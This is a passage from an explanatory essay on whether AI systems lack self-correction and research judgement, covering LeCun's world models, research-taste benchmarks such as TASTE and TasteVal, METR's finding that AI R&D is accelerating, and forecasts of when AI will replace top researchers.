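where s(t) is a summary of the situation at time t, a(t) is an action and f is what the system has learned about how the world responds. To plan, the system tries out different sequences of actions in f, compares the predicted results with its goal and chooses the sequence that comes closest. It takes the first action, observes what really happens and plans again. The summary leaves out details that don't matter, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree.

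LeCun argues that text alone won't produce human-level intelligence, and he often supports this with an estimate of how much children see. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second, that comes to around 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much data as the text that trains a large language model. The child has read none of that text but understands that a cup pushed off a table will fall.

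A world model would let a system correct mistakes before acting. A language model that deletes the wrong folder has to detect the mistake afterwards, while a planner could predict the missing files and choose another action. Self-correction would then be part of planning and need no separate training. However, this check depends on the world model's accuracy, and an inaccurate model would predict success for some plans that fail.

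Some direct evidence suggests that the approach works. In 2025, LeCun's colleagues at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It controlled robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and picked up and placed objects successfully in 65% to 80% of attempts. These are simple movements, and the results don't show that the same design could write software or prove theorems.

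Language models have gone much further than one would expect from LeCun's argument. The systems that proved famous theorems in 2026 did so by producing text. 凤凰网 reports that Browne, despite his complaints, found GPT-6.2 Astra absurdly good at using a computer and world-class at 3D work and games, where predicting the result of an action matters. Such models may have learned enough about how the world behaves without a separate component for it.

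LeCun's case is stronger for physical work. Even Erdil's predictions for 2027 include only simple physical tasks, such as a robot folding laundry at roughly human speed. The Remote Labor Index does not cover physical work, so rising scores on it do not weaken this part of LeCun's case. But most definitions of AGI concern cognitive tasks, and a system could meet them without being able to do physical work.

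### Judging what research is worth doing

If AI systems can find the missing learning methods themselves, the limit may be how well they do research. Much of that work is now fast. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI makes the coding ten times faster and changes nothing else, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8

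Even if code were free and instant, their output would only double. Judgement now takes up 91% of the remaining time, so it has become the bottleneck in the sense of having the most leverage, as the zip station did in the tote-bag workshop. This can happen without anyone's judgement getting worse.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models have this judgement. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements, then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that the researchers felt strongly about, which left 92 pairs of proposals with a clear favourite. They estimate that another researcher would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

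With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95 of 100 trials, so Fable 5's score was barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, though the models had improved a lot at mathematics over the same months.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, though, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to the best research. One reader in the online discussion of *TASTE* estimated that the human raters spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that Fable 5 used very few tokens and had no web search. If so, both the raters and the model may have lacked the chance to form a considered opinion.

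*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured judgement by its results and found the opposite. It used eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist attacks. The model being tested designed experiments but could not write code. A separate agent, the same one for every participant, ran each experiment and reported the results. The model then decided what to try next, until it had used 40 hours on one high-end chip. Two or more human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and their best attempt was the standard for comparison.

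The measure of judgement was

multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed

to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has risen much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have thus improved more at reaching a good result quickly than at reaching a better one.

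The two tests differ in the feedback they give. In TasteVal, every experiment returns a score, so a model can see that a choice failed and change course. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick results that are easy to verify. In TASTE, the model has to judge a proposal before anyone has tried it. Models' research judgement seems to be good when they can correct it against an outside check and poor otherwise.

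In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested judgement without feedback on a larger scale. They gave six models the research literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The models matched the research communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. A proposal that nobody pursued might still be valuable, but when experts judged non-matching proposals and non-matching human papers without knowing which was which, they rated the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed. The comparison may favour people, because researchers usually don't publish ideas that failed, and the AI proposals hadn't been filtered in this way.

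*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment that gives the self-correction claim its best support in this debate. Researchers took questions from unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference and asked AI agents to design a study, carry it out and evaluate the results. The papers' human authors then graded the work. The agents handled the engineering but ignored feedback and kept going when an approach had clearly failed. According to the study, they could not recognise that "the right move is to start over".

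Abandoning a failed approach is self-correction at the scale of a whole project, but it is only part of research judgement. The same agents were also bad at choosing hypotheses and at deciding what evidence would settle a question. These failures came first, because an agent can't notice that its approach has failed if it hasn't decided what would count as failure. TasteVal gave its models a score to maximise, so they didn't have to decide this themselves.

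Good judgement about which questions to ask may matter less than it seems. Patel quotes Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that they solved a famous open problem without this ability. He adds that mathematicians value new concepts for their own sake, while AI companies mainly want methods that improve their models. Trying many ordinary ideas would therefore be more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

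### No single missing faculty

Some forecasters think that no particular ability is the bottleneck to general intelligence, and that more computing power, better data and AI systems that speed up research will together be enough. The main recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

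The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, therefore calculate that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times what it was. This matches crediting AI with 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.

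The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how the team weighed it.

METR looked for anything that might stop the acceleration of AI R&D. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks and no strong diminishing returns. If weak self-correction were holding back AI progress as a whole, METR might have seen signs of it. But much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers, where tests and other checks can make up for poor self-correction, so the finding is weaker evidence about work without such checks.

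There is also evidence that past progress came from ordinary improvements, without anyone first having to identify a missing faculty. Patel describes a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in initial training than better designs did. Most of the gains in data came from better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples.

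On this basis, Lifland and colleagues now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this only a 50% chance before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, a researcher, puts the chance of that at one in three.

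Even these forecasters treat research judgement as more important than other abilities, though they expect it to keep improving by the same means as the rest. One of the methods that Lifland and colleagues use extends the recent growth in "research taste" in a straight line until it passes the best people, which happens in July or September 2027 depending on the assumptions. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own measurements into the AI Futures Project's earlier model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. If models' judgement is closer to what TASTE found than to what TasteVal found, these dates are too early.

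Their record is a reason for caution because they have both overestimated and underestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. They then underestimated progress. Less than three months before METR's report, the most aggressive version of their model put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026 at under 4%.

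Erdil accepts much of the same evidence but draws a weaker conclusion. He and Kokotajlo disagree about what happens if AI systems improve AI software while the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Kokotajlo thinks each improvement will help produce the next, leading to a burst of progress, while Erdil thinks the improvements may soon run into limits. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

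An earlier interview with Erdil and the economist Tamay Besiroglu, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, compares AI with the Industrial Revolution. More horsepower was part of that change, but so were new farming methods, transport, law, finance and cities. None of these would have achieved much alone. If AI is like this, improving any single ability brings only a small gain until the others catch up. Self-correction would then matter, but so would memory, data, computing power and how companies organise their work.

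Ramez Naam found that estimates based on METR's measure far exceed the time horizons seen in work inside OpenAI and Google, which supports the same conclusion. Poor self-correction could explain the gap, since everyday work has fewer automatic checks than benchmark tasks. Missing context, unclear instructions or an inability to learn a company's habits could explain it equally well, and the comparison cannot separate these causes. The Remote Labor Index has the same limitation. It shows that agents now complete two projects in five, but no published breakdown shows how many of Fable 5.2's failures were errors it could have found and repaired, and how many came from skills it lacked.
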